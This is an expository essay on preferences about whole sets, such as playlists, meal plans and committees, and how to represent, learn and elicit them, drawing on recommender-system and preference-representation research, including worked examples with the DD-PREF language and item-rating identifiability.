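# Eliciting preferences about whole sets from users of AI systems through dialogue

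## What a preference about a set is

People often ask AI systems for a set of items, such as a playlist, a week of dinners, an itinerary, or ten possible names for a shop. A set can succeed or fail as a whole however good its individual items are, and people have preferences about the whole set as well as about each item.

Suppose Maya asks an assistant for two hours of music for a dinner with old friends. Using years of her ratings, the assistant returns thirty songs, all of which she likes. She still rejects the list, because eleven of the songs are by the same singer, and because half the list is quiet piano and half is dance music, though either style alone would have suited the evening. If the assistant asked her to strike out the bad songs, she could not name any.

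These terms make her objection easier to state. An *item* is one member of a collection, such as a song in Maya's case, or a course in a meal, an answer, a step or an action. *Item-level feedback* is a rating, like, dislike or approval of a single item, and it is all the assistant had from Maya. A *set-level preference* is a preference about a collection that can't be computed by adding up a separate value for each item. *Elicitation* means finding out what someone prefers by asking questions or showing options.

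### When values add up and when they don't

The simplest way to value a collection is to give each item a fixed value and add them up. Economists call such a value additive. This works quite well for an apple and a hat. If the apple is worth $5 to someone and the hat $7, the two together are worth $12, because owning a hat doesn't change how an apple tastes.

Now swap the hat for a loaf of bread and ask two people, Alice and Bob.

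| What the person gets | Additive value | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Bread | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| Apple and bread | $12 | $9 | $15 |

Alice's and Bob's values for each item alone are the same as those in the additive column, but they value the pair differently. For Alice, the apple and the bread are *substitutes*: eating one makes her less hungry for the other, so the pair is worth $3 less than the sum of their separate values. For Bob, who likes to eat them together, they are *complements*, and the pair is worth $3 more than that sum. The *interaction* is the difference between the value of the items together and the sum of their separate values.

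The *marginal value* of an item is what it adds to the set already chosen. When the bread is already in the basket, an apple adds $2 for Alice and $8 for Bob. Both would value the apple at $5 by itself, so a complete answer to "what is an apple worth to you?" depends on what else is in the basket.

Prices also show that a change in one item can make someone drop another. With both goods at $6, Bob buys both and comes out $3 ahead. If the price of bread rises to $10, he buys nothing. The apple still costs $6, but that is too much for an apple on its own.

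Whether items are complements or substitutes can depend on what else is in the set. Two people who want to play tennis might value one racket at $10, two at $30 and three at $40. The second racket adds twice as much as the first because it makes a game possible, while the third adds only $10 because it is a spare.

In the extreme case of substitution, a person wants only one piece of fruit, so an apple and a pear together are worth no more to her than the better of the two. This case marks the boundary between two kinds of set. *Generic Preferences over Subsets of Structured Objects* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes sets whose items a person will receive together from sets of alternatives, of which only one will come about. Ten restaurants on a screen are usually alternatives, because the diner will pick one. Variety among them is useful because the program doesn't know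 what she wants tonight, and a program that did know could do without it. But if the program plans a week of dinners, she will eat all seven, so it would have to vary them even if it knew her tastes perfectly.

### The kinds of wish people have

*Cohesion* is the degree to which the items of a set fit one theme or purpose. In *More of an Art than a Science*, Cunningham, Bainbridge and Falconer studied how people put together playlists and mixes (a mix has a set length and a strong theme, and is often a gift). They found that a good mix has an organizing principle, such as the sound of the cello, the end of an affair, or the word "eye" in every title. Cohesion is easiest to check when the theme is stated, because a machine can then compare each song with the theme separately.

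A preference for cohesion is harder to express when there is no stated theme. *Modeling and Learning User Preferences Over Sets* (Wagstaff, desJardins and Eaton, 2010) describes someone choosing toy blocks for a castle who wants the blocks to be similar in color but does not care which color. A list of favorite blocks cannot express this preference, because it depends on how the blocks' colors match one another.

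*Diversity* is the degree to which the items differ from one another on the features that matter to the user. As Wagstaff and colleagues note, a party host may have a favorite artist and still not want a playlist of only that artist, because each additional song by the artist adds less. Binshtok and colleagues describe a newspaper reader who would rather read about Britney Spears than about anything else, but who may find two near-identical articles about her less interesting than one about her and one about the Spice Girls. The features that matter depend on the user, so a playlist of thirty singers at one tempo is varied to one listener and monotonous to another.

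*Coverage* means that each need is met by at least one item in the set. A suitcase for a week in the mountains should hold something for rain, something for cold and something to wear to dinner. Variety does not guarantee coverage, since a suitcase could hold five very different hats and no shoes.

*Balance* and *quotas* concern counts and proportions, as when a family wants as many vegetarian dinners as meat ones. Binshtok and colleagues use a more intricate running example, in which a president is choosing three senators for a committee. He wants at least two who are Republican or conservative and, less urgently, one liberal, to give an appearance of balance. If the committee leans his way, he wants at least two experienced members, so that its recommendations carry weight. If it doesn't, he would rather have mostly inexperienced members, whom he can influence more easily. So whether experience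 counts for or against a senator depends on who else is on the committee.

A *cap on a total* limits how much the whole set may cost, weigh or last. Holiday budgets work this way, and so does the wish for a trip with no more than two museums. The mix-makers Cunningham and colleagues studied mostly tried to fill a CD without cropping a song. One always picked twice as much music as would fit, then forced themselves to cut. Under a cap, each item leaves less room for the others, so a long song may be worth including on one list but not on another.

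Finally, some items *belong together*. Wagstaff and colleagues observe that Queen's "We Will Rock You" and "We Are the Champions" nearly always come as a pair, and that playing only one would greatly reduce its value. An interviewee in the study by Cunningham and colleagues gave the same two songs as an example of songs to play in sequence.

On a single feature, more cohesion roughly means less diversity, since a playlist cannot be slow throughout and also range evenly from slow to fast. But people judge a set on several features at once, and they can want cohesion on one and diversity on another. Maya would have been content with one mood and many singers. Wagstaff and colleagues imagine a healthy eater who wants food that is low in fat throughout and mixed in protein, and is happy with steak, salad and a muffin. *DD-PREF*, a formal language for set preferences, therefore records the desired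 spread separately for each feature.

People may want only a moderate amount of variety in any one feature of a set. One interviewee, who mixed fast, slow and sad songs, aimed for a list that was "not too samey but not so random it's completely un-listenable". A system that had learned only that she likes variety would give her too much of it.

### Sets, batches and plans

Strictly speaking, a set has no order. Personal playlists come close to this because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, people usually play them on shuffle, while the order of a formal mix usually matters. A list can also be partly ordered. Three interviewees wanted a chain of two or three songs to stay in order inside an otherwise shuffled list, which the popular players of the time could not do.

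A *batch* is a group of outputs or actions that a system produces together, or that a person judges under one purpose. Its order need not matter. Ten shop names in reply to one request are a batch, and so are forty emails that an assistant proposes to delete. The items in each example form a batch because they share a purpose, and a person may care about the batch in all the ways that Maya cares about a playlist.

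A *plan* is an ordered series of steps toward a goal. The value of a step can depend on when it is taken. For example, booking a non-refundable hotel is sensible once the flight is certain but a gamble before then. Removing a song from a playlist leaves a slightly shorter playlist, but removing a step from a plan may make later steps useless or even harmful.

### Where the question came from

Economists encountered this problem in combinatorial auctions, where many goods are for sale at once and bidders can bid on packages. If Bob had to bid on the apple and the bread separately, he might offer $7 for the apple, expecting to get the bread too, and end up with only the apple, which he values at $5 on its own. With a package bid, he can avoid that risk by offering up to $15 for the pair and nothing for either item alone.

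Wagstaff and colleagues point out that auction research mostly identifies goods only by name. A bidder prefers one list of lots to another, and this implies nothing about goods outside the sale. That is enough for an auction but not for a personalized newspaper, because tomorrow's articles do not exist when the reader states her preferences. Binshtok and colleagues therefore describe items by their attributes, so that a reader can state once what she wants from an edition and a program can apply it to whatever articles come in.

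The obvious way for recommender systems, which suggest items such as films, books or songs, to choose a set was to rank everything by how much the person would probably like it and show the top of the ranking. Researchers noticed that a set chosen this way could be worth less than the sum of its items' values, and the difference between the two became known as the *portfolio effect*. Some early remedies applied only to narrow cases. Wagstaff and colleagues mention one for television, which was to recommend only the next episode of a series.

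Early conversational recommenders were designed to find a single item. *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (Thompson, Göker and Langley, 2004) describes one example, the Adaptive Place Advisor, a restaurant guide from the early 2000s that users spoke to. The program asked about one attribute at a time, such as cuisine or parking, and discarded restaurants that didn't fit. If none fit, it offered to relax a requirement. When only a few remained, it proposed them one at a time until the user accepted one. Across conversations, it built a model of each user that included how much cuisine mattered to them compared with price, which cuisines they tended to ask for, and how often they accepted each restaurant when the program proposed it.

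Thompson and colleagues also listed "combination" and "diversity" preferences among the things that shape a user's behavior, but said their system did not model them. Both terms were narrower than they sound. A combination preference concerned the features of a single restaurant. For example, a user might accept places in San Francisco only if they have valet parking. Diversity was mostly about how long the program should wait before suggesting the same restaurant or type of food again, though it also included the user's tolerance for unfamiliar places. For the next version, the researchers planned to multiply a restaurant's score by a factor that is low just after the user chooses it and rises toward one after the user's preferred interval. This would have made a month of dinners more varied, but each conversation would still have ended in one restaurant, and the system could not have recorded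 a preference about how Friday's and Saturday's dinners go together.

Later work on conversational recommendation covered whole sets. *Bundle MCR* (2022) extended multi-round conversational recommendation to bundles. The system opens several slots, suggests items for them, keeps what the user accepts and then opens new slots, so the bundle's final size depends on the user's replies. The user still accepts items slot by slot. In *Beyond Single Items*, Chaganty, Leszczynski and colleagues (2023) collected conversations in which people build entire playlists. The earlier datasets they compared all covered single recommendations.

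### What one rating leaves open

Playlists are a low-stakes example of a problem that arises whenever people tell an AI system what they want by judging single outputs. Approval of one output does not, by itself, show what a person wants from the collection it will join. An instruction such as "keep it friendly" applies to each e-mail separately, so a system can follow it forty times and still send forty nearly identical e-mails.

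Suppose a shop owner asks for ten names, and she gives the first one, a pun, a thumbs-up. She may want nine more puns, or she may feel that one pun is enough and want the other nine to be as different from it as possible. Her thumbs-up is the same in both cases, so the system would have to ask her about the list as a whole to know what to write next.

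## Ways to write a set preference down

To choose the shop's other nine names, or a better playlist for Maya, a program needs a record of the preference that lets it compare sets. A richer record can capture more kinds of preference, but it usually takes more numbers, which someone has to supply. The counts for thirty songs are as follows.

| What the program stores | Numbers for 30 songs | A wish it can record |
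|---|---|---|
| A score for each song | 30 | "I like this one" |
| Scores plus an interaction for each pair | 30 + 435 | "These two belong together" |
| Rules about counts | A few per rule, however many songs there are | "At most three by any one singer" |
| Scores plus a penalty for similarity | 30, plus one setting | "Each song like the last adds less" |
| A value for every set of five | 142,506 | Any wish about sets of five |

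The table is ordered only roughly from least to most expressive. For example, a count rule can express a limit that pair interactions cannot, but it cannot link two particular songs as pair interactions can.

### From single scores to a full table

With one score per song, a program compares two playlists by adding up their songs' scores. The best playlist of five is then always the five top-rated songs, however they sound together. A ranking of the songs holds even less information than scores. *Representing Preferences Among Sets*, by Brewka, Truszczynski and Woltran, discusses methods that extend a ranking of items to a ranking of sets, and describes them as limited in what they can express, although the resulting orderings capture some general principles.

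The program can store a number for each pair of songs, and value a playlist by adding its songs' scores and the numbers for all the pairs in it. Thirty songs form 435 pairs. Pair numbers can represent Alice's −$3 for apple and bread, Bob's +$3 for his pair, and the preference about the two Queen songs, but not the value of the tennis rackets. One racket was worth $10 and two were worth $30, so each pair must add $10. Three rackets contain three pairs, which brings their total to $60, but the players value them at $40. Correcting the total requires a separate number for the triple, and thirty items form 4,060 triples.

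Pair interactions also handle limits badly. Suppose Maya is happy with up to three songs by one singer. A penalty on every pair of songs by the same singer starts at the second song, which she doesn't mind. It also grows fast, because three songs make three pairs and eleven make 55.

A rule about counts can put the limit where she wants it. In *Preferences over Sets*, Brafman, Domshlak and colleagues (2006) developed a way to write such rules for tasks like programming a film festival, editing a newspaper or putting together a team. They treat each possible set as a single item whose attributes are properties of the set, so any method for stating preferences about single items also works for sets.

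Binshtok and colleagues show how this works for the president's committee. They express his wishes as three yes-or-no properties about the committee's leaning, its experience and whether it includes a liberal. Whether he wants experience depends on the leaning, so those two properties share a table of values.

| | At least two experienced | Fewer than two experienced |
|---|---|---|
| At least two Republican or conservative | 10 | 8 |
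| Fewer than two Republican or conservative | 2 | 5 |

Including a liberal member adds 1 to a committee's score. Suppose there are four candidates for the three seats: an inexperienced conservative Republican, an experienced ultra-conservative Republican, an experienced conservative Democrat and an experienced liberal Democrat. The committee without the liberal scores 10. The other three possible committees each score 11, and the record can't rank them because it covers only the three properties. The same five numbers would work for a list of a hundred senators.

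The president can also avoid numbers by stating which value of a property he prefers under which conditions, and which properties matter more. Some pairs of committees may then have no ranking. Wagstaff and colleagues object to this for their own purposes, because they want to be able to compare any two sets.

Finding the best set under count rules can be slow. *Computing Optimal Subsets* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, 2007) showed that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. One shortcut uses the fact that sets with the same properties are equally good. Three yes-or-no properties have only eight combinations, so a program can start from the best combination and check whether any available set achieves it. Binshtok and colleagues tried both this shortcut and a direct search through sets on choosing five films for a three-day festival, with preferences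 over as many as fourteen properties. They report that the direct search did not scale up.

Many set preferences involve *diminishing returns*. If set B contains every item in set A, then adding a new item to B raises the value by no more than adding it to A. A value with this property is called *submodular*. Alice's value for apple and bread is submodular, and so is coverage, since a second raincoat meets no new need in a suitcase that already has one. Bob's value is not submodular, because bread makes an apple worth more to him. Submodularity doesn't by itself shorten the record, but some submodular values have very short descriptions. For coverage, a list of the needs each item meets is enough.

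The best-known method for penalizing repetition comes from text search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed *maximal marginal relevance*, which builds a list one document at a time. At each step it gives every remaining document this score and takes the highest:

λ × relevance to the query − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest document already chosen

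The setting λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1, and lower values penalize repetition more. Suppose the newspaper reader's list already has one article about Britney Spears. A second has relevance 0.88 and similarity 0.95 to the first, while an article on the Spice Girls has relevance 0.60 and similarity 0.30. With λ at 0.5, the second Spears article scores about −0.04 and the Spice Girls article 0.15, so the formula picks the Spice Girls article. With λ at 0.9, the scores are about 0.70 and 0.51, and it picks the Spears article. The choice switches at about 0.7. The reader doesn't have to supply the 435 similarities among thirty articles, because a program can compute them from the text. However, the formula can only penalize similarity. It has no setting for a playlist whose songs should go together, and it would tend to separate the two Queen songs if they sound alike.

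A table with a value for every set can record any preference, but it takes too long to fill in. At ten seconds per answer, valuing the 142,506 sets of five that can be made from 30 songs would take more than sixteen days without a break. There are over a billion sets of all sizes, and each new song doubles that number. Bidders in auctions can shorten the table with an "XOR bid", which lists only the packages they want and lets them win at most one.

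### What DD-PREF stores

Count rules suit wishes with a threshold, such as "at least two", but are awkward for a wish like the castle builder's, which is about how closely colors match. Binshtok and colleagues point out that their general approach could include diversity as another property of a set, but the language they work out in detail only compares counts. DD-PREF ("diversity and depth preferences") deals with spread directly.

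One way to write down a set preference is to record three things for each feature of the items, such as the size of a block or the tempo of a song. The *quality function* scores each possible value of the feature from 0 to 1. The *desired diversity* ranges from 0, if the items should all have the same value, to 1, if their values should be spread out evenly. The *weight* is how much the feature matters, also from 0 to 1.

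In the castle example from Wagstaff and colleagues, the builder needs large blocks for structure and small ones for decoration. The quality function for size is therefore high at both ends and low in the middle, with a desired diversity of 1 and a weight of 1. Any color will do, so the quality function for color is flat, with a desired diversity of 0.2 and a weight of 0.5. A block's location in the storeroom has a weight of 0.

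A program then computes two figures for a set. The *depth match* averages the quality scores of the items, giving more weight to the features that matter more. The *diversity match* compares the diversity of the set with the desired diversity. For each feature it is

1 − (desired diversity − actual diversity)²

and the program again takes a weighted average over the features. The value of the whole set is

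(1 − α) × depth match + α × diversity match

where α (alpha) sets the balance between the two. If α is 0, the program ranks items one by one and takes the top of the list, so the diversity match is what makes this a set-level preference. Squaring the gap means that a set can be too diverse as well as not diverse enough, which suits people who want only moderate variety.

DD-PREF treats each feature separately, so it cannot record a preference for red blocks only when they are small. It also describes items only by their features, so it cannot record that two particular songs belong together. Wagstaff and colleagues acknowledge the first limit but say that treating features separately seemed reasonable in the domains they studied.

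### How a tight cluster can count as diverse

The least intuitive part of DD-PREF is how it measures actual diversity. It does so through *skew*, the amount by which the values depart from an even spread. For a list of values v₁ to vᵣ, sorted from lowest to highest, the calculation goes like this:

1. Keep the lowest and highest values fixed and work out the evenly spaced list e₁ to eᵣ between them.
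2. Add up the squared gaps between the real values and the evenly spaced ones: Σ(vᵢ − eᵢ)².
3. Divide by the largest total possible for a list with the same ends and length. This occurs when all the values but one sit at the same end.

The result is the skew, and diversity is 1 minus the skew.

Suppose four songs have tempos of 80, 90, 150 and 160 beats per minute. An even spread would be 80, 106.7, 133.3 and 160. The two middle songs are each 16.7 beats per minute off, so the squared gaps add up to 555.6. Dividing this by the largest possible total, 3,555.6, gives a skew of 0.156 and a diversity of about 0.84.

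Few listeners could tell apart four songs with tempos of 118, 119, 121 and 122. These tempos are very close to the even spread between 118 and 122, which is 118, 119.3, 120.7 and 122, so the skew is 0.025 and the diversity is 0.975. The formula gives this tight cluster a higher diversity score because it measures evenness over the range the songs cover, however narrow.

When every item in a list has the same value, calculating the skew would mean dividing zero by zero, so Wagstaff and colleagues set it to 0 "for completeness". Four songs at 120 beats per minute therefore have a diversity of 1, the maximum, even though the same paper describes a desired diversity of 0 as a preference for items that all have the same value. If one of the songs were at 121 instead, diversity would drop to 0.

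One of the paper's examples runs into this. A builder wants a tower of uniform color, so the desired diversity for color is 0. Under the convention, ten blocks of one color have a diversity of 1, the worst possible match, while nine blocks of one color and one of another have a diversity of 0, a perfect match. The program used in the experiments may have handled this case differently, since the published formulas are not always a reliable guide. For example, in *DD-PREF*, the 2005 paper that introduced the language, desJardins and Wagstaff give the diversity term as the squared error itself, which would reward a bad match. The 2010 version subtracts the squared error from 1.

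In their 2005 paper, desJardins and Wagstaff acknowledge a related weakness in their diversity measure, which does not account for how much of the possible range a set covers. Any two different values have a diversity of 1, because two points are always evenly spaced. They suggest changing the definition or adding a separate term for coverage.

Wagstaff and colleagues later list several alternative measures. The simplest compares the values with an even spread over the feature's whole possible range. The last column below applies this to tempos from 60 to 180, dividing by the largest possible total of squared gaps for four songs.

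| Tempos | Diversity over the observed range | Diversity over 60–180 |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 90, 150, 160 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 118, 119, 121, 122 | 0.975 | 0.67 |
| 120, 120, 120, 121 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 120, 120, 120, 120 | 1 (by convention) | 0.64 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 1 (by convention) | 0 |

The ranking now better matches how the lists sound, and a small change in one song no longer has much effect. But four identical songs still score 0.64 if they are in the middle of the range and 0 if they are at the bottom, though a listener would find both lists equally monotonous.

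Another suggestion is to fit a straight line to the values without fixing its ends. This would not help with the tight cluster, which already lies close to a straight line. A third suggestion is entropy, a measure of how evenly items fall into categories. If the categories are slow, medium and fast, the cluster around 120 has an entropy of zero and the list from 80 to 160 scores higher. But someone has to choose the categories, and a listener might set different boundaries. Wagstaff and colleagues say that no one measure is likely to work equally well in every domain.

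A person who asks for "a diverse playlist" has not given a program enough information to choose the songs. If the program interprets her request as a desired diversity of 1 for tempo, the list with tightly clustered tempos has a diversity match of 0.999, and the list with tempos from 80 to 160 has 0.976. Under that interpretation, the program would choose the four songs that sound the same.

### Building a set one item at a time

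A program usually can't score every possible set, even with a perfect formula. DD-PREF comes with a *greedy* method called DD-Select, which repeatedly adds the item that most improves the set and never removes one. It can't measure diversity until the set has two items, so it runs once with each item in the pool as the starting point and keeps the best finished set.

To choose five songs out of thirty, the program scores 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 = 110 sets from each start, or 3,300 over all thirty starts, compared with 142,506 for a full search. For ten blocks out of a hundred, it scores 85,500 sets instead of about 17 trillion. The work grows in proportion to m × k² × n², where m is the number of features, k is the number of items to choose and n is the number of items in the pool.

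In *DD-PREF*, desJardins and Wagstaff compared greedy selection with a full search on pools of fifty blocks, choosing two, three or four. The greedy sets came close to the best possible value in every case, but these sets are small, and greedy selection has no general guarantee. If apples and bread cost $7.25 each, Bob would lose money on either one alone but gain $0.50 on the pair, so a program that considers one purchase at a time buys him nothing. If the value is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, and extra items never lower it, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 63 percent of the best value possible for a set of that size.

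The same paper also shows that a good search can do worse than random selection when it works from the wrong preference. The greedy method picked fourteen blocks out of 200 for a mosaic, and desJardins and Wagstaff then scored them as blocks for a tower. These blocks averaged 0.31, while blocks picked at random averaged 0.41.

### Learning the numbers from example sets

Few people could draw a quality function for their own taste in music, but many would often find it easier to show a few sets they like. *Learning User Preferences for Sets of Objects* (desJardins, Eaton and Wagstaff, 2006) therefore introduced a way to learn a DD-PREF record from such examples alone. Wagstaff and colleagues later refined and tested the method.

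The program builds the quality function by placing a small bell curve over each value in the examples, adding the curves and rescaling the result so that its peak is 1. Values that turn up often therefore count as good. The program sets the desired diversity to the average diversity of the example sets. It then adjusts the weights to bring the value of each example as close to 1 as it can. It doesn't learn α, which someone has to set.

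Wagstaff and colleagues point out that treating frequency as quality is risky. If the songs someone loves are rare in the collection she chose from, few of them will appear in her playlists, and the program may treat them as unwanted.

The method would also have trouble with Maya's wish for quiet piano or dance music but not both. Suppose she offers one playlist with tempos of 78, 79, 81 and 82 and another with 158, 159, 161 and 162. Each has a diversity of 0.975, so that becomes the desired diversity, and the quality function peaks near 80 and 160. The mixed list of 80, 90, 150 and 160, which is what she complained about, then loses less than 0.02 on its diversity match.

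Wagstaff and colleagues first tested the learning on toy blocks, with true preferences they had written themselves for four tasks: the castle, the tower, a mosaic and a selection of blocks for a child. For each task, DD-Select used the true preference to pick ten blocks from each of many random pools of a hundred. The program learned from forty of these sets and then chose ten blocks from a new pool. Its choices overlapped with those made under the true preference by 67 percent for the tower, 75 percent for the castle, 77 percent for the mosaic and 85 percent for the child; chance would give 10 percent. The best α was 0.7 for the castle and 0.8 for the other tasks.

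These are good scores, but the same formula produced both the examples and the answers. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a preference that already has the form of DD-PREF, which is easier than capturing what a person wants. Some of the recovered numbers were also wrong. For the tower, the program gave a block's storage location as much weight as its size, though location didn't matter. When the researchers used the learned preferences to score 1,000 random sets, the castle and child scores had a correlation of 0.91, although the castle needs similar colors and the child wants many. Part of this correlation reflects real agreement, since both tasks call for blocks with few sides.

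The music test used 1,021 songs from three classical radio stations, special Christmas and Mozart programming on one of them, and a student's rock collection. The program used only each song's length, tempo, year of composition and composer's year of birth. Its task was to pick out a real ten-song playlist that the researchers had mixed with forty other songs. Random picks would overlap with the real playlist by 20 percent. The program's overlap was well above that for all six sources at every setting that gave some weight to depth, and was highest for the rock and Mozart playlists.

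For those two sources, the best value of α was 0, which ignores diversity. The Christmas playlists did best at 0.6, and for ordinary classical programming the choice of α made little difference. Wagstaff and colleagues conclude that an intermediate α was best in almost every case across their three experiments. That is a generous reading of the music results, in which only the Christmas playlists clearly benefited from the diversity term. Dates alone can also do much to distinguish rock songs from the rest of a mostly classical pool.

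### Testing DD-PREF on people's own choices

The remaining tests used 100 photographs that a Mars test rover had taken on Earth. A rover on Mars can take more pictures than it can send back to Earth, so it would help if the rover could choose the set that scientists would want. The program described each picture by the percentage that was sky, rock, rock layers, light soil, dark soil and shadow.

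In the first version, which desJardins and Wagstaff report in *DD-PREF*, users picked their best twenty of the hundred pictures. The program inferred each user's preferences from five favorites in a separate ranking task and then chose twenty pictures itself. On average, no more than eight of them matched the user's own, compared with four by chance. Yet the program's sets scored 0.999 on the formula, while the users' own sets scored 0.995 and 0.994 for the two users whose results the paper reports. The researchers suggest that the users may have been inconsistent, or that the six percentages did not capture what they valued in the pictures. In either case, a near-perfect score did not show that a user would have chosen the set.

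For the later version, Wagstaff and colleagues asked two geologists and four non-experts to choose the best five pictures from each of five groups of twenty. The program learned from four groups and chose for the fifth. At the best settings of α, its choices overlapped with the non-experts' by 40 to 60 percent and with the geologists' by 36 to 44 percent, compared with 25 percent by chance. Intermediate settings usually did best, which is clearer support for including diversity than the music results provide.

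A year later, the researchers asked the same people to compare the sets they had chosen with sets from the program and with random ones, without telling them which was which. A score of 1 meant that the user liked both sets equally, and a lower score meant that the user preferred their own. Excluding one geologist, the averages were 0.58 for the program with α at 0, 0.52 with α at 0.5, and 0.44 for random sets. The paper's text ranks the 0.5 setting first, but its average is the second highest. Each average comes from only 25 comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the study can't show whether the diversity term improved the sets. Even the program's advantage over random sets is modest.

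The geologist the researchers left out preferred the random sets to everything else, including his own earlier choices. His original sets had suggested that he preferred low diversity, and the researchers think his preferences had probably drifted during the year. He explained that such choices "depend sensitively on the context in which the images are taken". Without knowing the context, he had chosen the most complete view of the scene he could get, with some landscapes and some close-ups of soil and rock. DD-PREF has no way to record what the images are for.

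## Why ratings of single items are not enough

A program can't fill in a record such as DD-PREF from item ratings alone, so the large numbers of ratings that many services already hold are not enough. Readers can check this by hand with an example of five songs.

### Five songs and three listeners

Nora, Dana and Theo each want a list of three songs, and a program has five to choose from. Songs A1, A2 and A3 are by one artist, and B and C are by two others. All three listeners give the songs the same ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.9 for A1 and A2, 0.8 for A3, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C. They differ only in how they feel about hearing the same artist again. Let λ be the amount that each pair of songs by the same artist adds to a list (it has nothing to do with the λ in maximal marginal relevance). The value of a list is then

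sum of the songs' ratings + λ × number of same-artist pairs

Nora doesn't care about repeats (λ = 0), Dana dislikes them (λ = −0.5), and Theo enjoys them (λ = +0.5).

| List | Sum of ratings | Same-artist pairs | Nora | Dana | Theo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2.6 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| A1, A2, B | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| A1, B, C | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A program that has only the ratings will give all three people the top three songs. That is the best choice for Nora and Theo, but for Dana it is the worst of the ten possible three-song lists. It is worth 1.1 to her, while the other nine are worth between 1.8 and 2.2.

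Collecting more ratings would not help. A single song contains no pairs, so λ does not affect how anyone rates it, and the three listeners would keep giving identical ratings however many songs they heard. Statisticians say that the data do not *identify* λ, meaning that every value of λ fits them equally well. The same argument applies to ratings of single answers from a language model and to rewards for single steps of a plan.

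### What one comparison adds

Suppose the program asks Dana whether she would rather have A1, A2 and A3, or A1, B and C, and she picks the second list. Both lists contain A1, so she is choosing between A2 and A3, whose ratings add up to 1.7, and B and C, whose ratings add up to 1.3. She gives up 0.4 in ratings to avoid three same-artist pairs, so each pair must lower the list's value to her by more than 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13. Her λ must therefore be below −0.13. If she had picked the first list, it would have to be above −0.13. Either answer narrows the range of λ, which her ratings of single items cannot do.

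One answer doesn't always determine which list is best. The top three songs are best when λ is above −0.05, two songs by the artist plus B are best when it is between −0.05 and −0.3, and A1, B and C are best when it is below −0.3. (A2 can replace A1 in the last list because they have the same rating.) Dana's first answer shows that her λ is below −0.13, so the program can ask her to compare A1, A2 and B with A1, B and C to find out whether it is above or below −0.3. Two comparisons are enough to find any listener's best list in this example.

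Nora and Theo would answer these questions identically, which doesn't matter here because the same list is best for both. To tell them apart, the program could ask each to choose between a list of A1 and A2 and a list of A1, B and C. Theo would choose the two songs, which are worth 2.3 to him, and Nora would choose the three.

The comparison works only alongside the ratings, because without them the program couldn't rule out that Dana likes B and C more than A2 and A3. The ratings also have to be fairly accurate. If those for A2, A3, B and C could each be off by 0.1, the gap of 0.4 could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and the threshold anything from 0 to −0.27. The calculation assumes that Dana minds every same-artist pair equally. If she minds some more than others, her choice shows only that the three penalties add up to more than 0.4.

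### A dislike that is not about the song

People often give feedback on a song while a list is playing, so their feedback may reflect the song's marginal value after what they have just heard. The table gives this value for A3 at three points.

| Already on the list | Nora | Dana | Theo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| A1 and A2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

After A1 and A2, Dana's list is better without A3, so she presses "dislike". If the program records this as a dislike of the song itself, it will be wrong. It will rank A3 below C and may stop offering it, although a list of A3, B and C would be worth 2.1 to her, close to her best. Which song gets the "dislike" depends on the order in which they play. If the player had started with A2 and A3, A1 would have added −0.1, and Dana would have pressed "dislike" on one of her two favorites. The program can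 also misjudge Theo's preferences, because A3 adds 1.8 to his list and so looks twice as good as A1, which he likes more.

Feedback on an item can also depend on things other than the user's taste. In *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (2023), a user study of recommendation lists with 106 participants, people selected lower-ranked items up to 33 percent less often than top-ranked ones, and the number of selections fell by up to 28 percent in later sessions. The difference between ranks may partly mean that the ranking was good, but fatigue seems a likelier cause of the decline over sessions than a change of taste. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) describes a study of why users ignore some recommended items. Their reasons varied, and some were grounds for showing the item again in the next round.

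### What a ranking of items implies

A program that knows only that someone prefers item x to item y can't yet tell how she would rank x alone, y alone and the two together. If she will get everything in the set, the pair comes first if she wants both items, in the middle if she wants x but not y, and last if she wants neither. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) describes six possible rankings of the three sets and gives at least one situation in which each makes sense. The remaining rankings arise when she will get only one item from the set, or when she values having a choice. According to lecture slides with the same title by Endriss (2011), a ranking of items implies "in general, nothing" about sets.

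To conclude more about sets from a ranking of single items, a program has to assume something about how the items combine. A common assumption is that every item is worth having and that swapping an item for a better one always improves the set, whatever else is in it. The conclusions that follow from a ranking under this assumption are called the *responsive set extension*. Set P is at least as good as set Q if each item in Q can be matched with its own item in P that the person likes at least as much. *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) uses this extension to divide goods among people who have ranked the individual goods.

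For example, A1 and B beat A3 and C, because A1 is better than A3 and B is better than C. The test can't rank A1 and C against A3 and B, because A1 beats both songs in the second pair and C beats neither. With the ratings above, both pairs are worth 1.5. If C's rating fell to 0.1, A3 and B would win by 1.5 to 1.0, and if it rose to 0.69, A1 and C would win by 1.59 to 1.5. The ranking of the five songs is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which pair is better, even for someone like Nora, whose values add up. The test also can't compare one excellent song with two decent ones.

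Aziz and colleagues prove that the test ranks P at least as high as Q exactly when all additive values with the same item ranking do. If each item in Q has its own partner in P that is at least as good, P's total can't be lower. If no such matching exists, there is some point in the ranking at or above which Q has more items than P. Q is then worth more if every item at or above that point has a value near 1 and every item below it has a value near 0. This happened when C fell to 0.1, because the second pair has two songs at least as good as B and the first has only one.

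The test settles 43 of the 45 comparisons between lists of three from the five songs. The two it leaves open compare A1, A2 and C with A3, B and either A1 or A2. But 27 of the 43 conclusions are false for Dana, because swapping in a higher-rated song can make her list worse, and the ranking of single songs doesn't show this.

### Readers and listeners who judged whole lists

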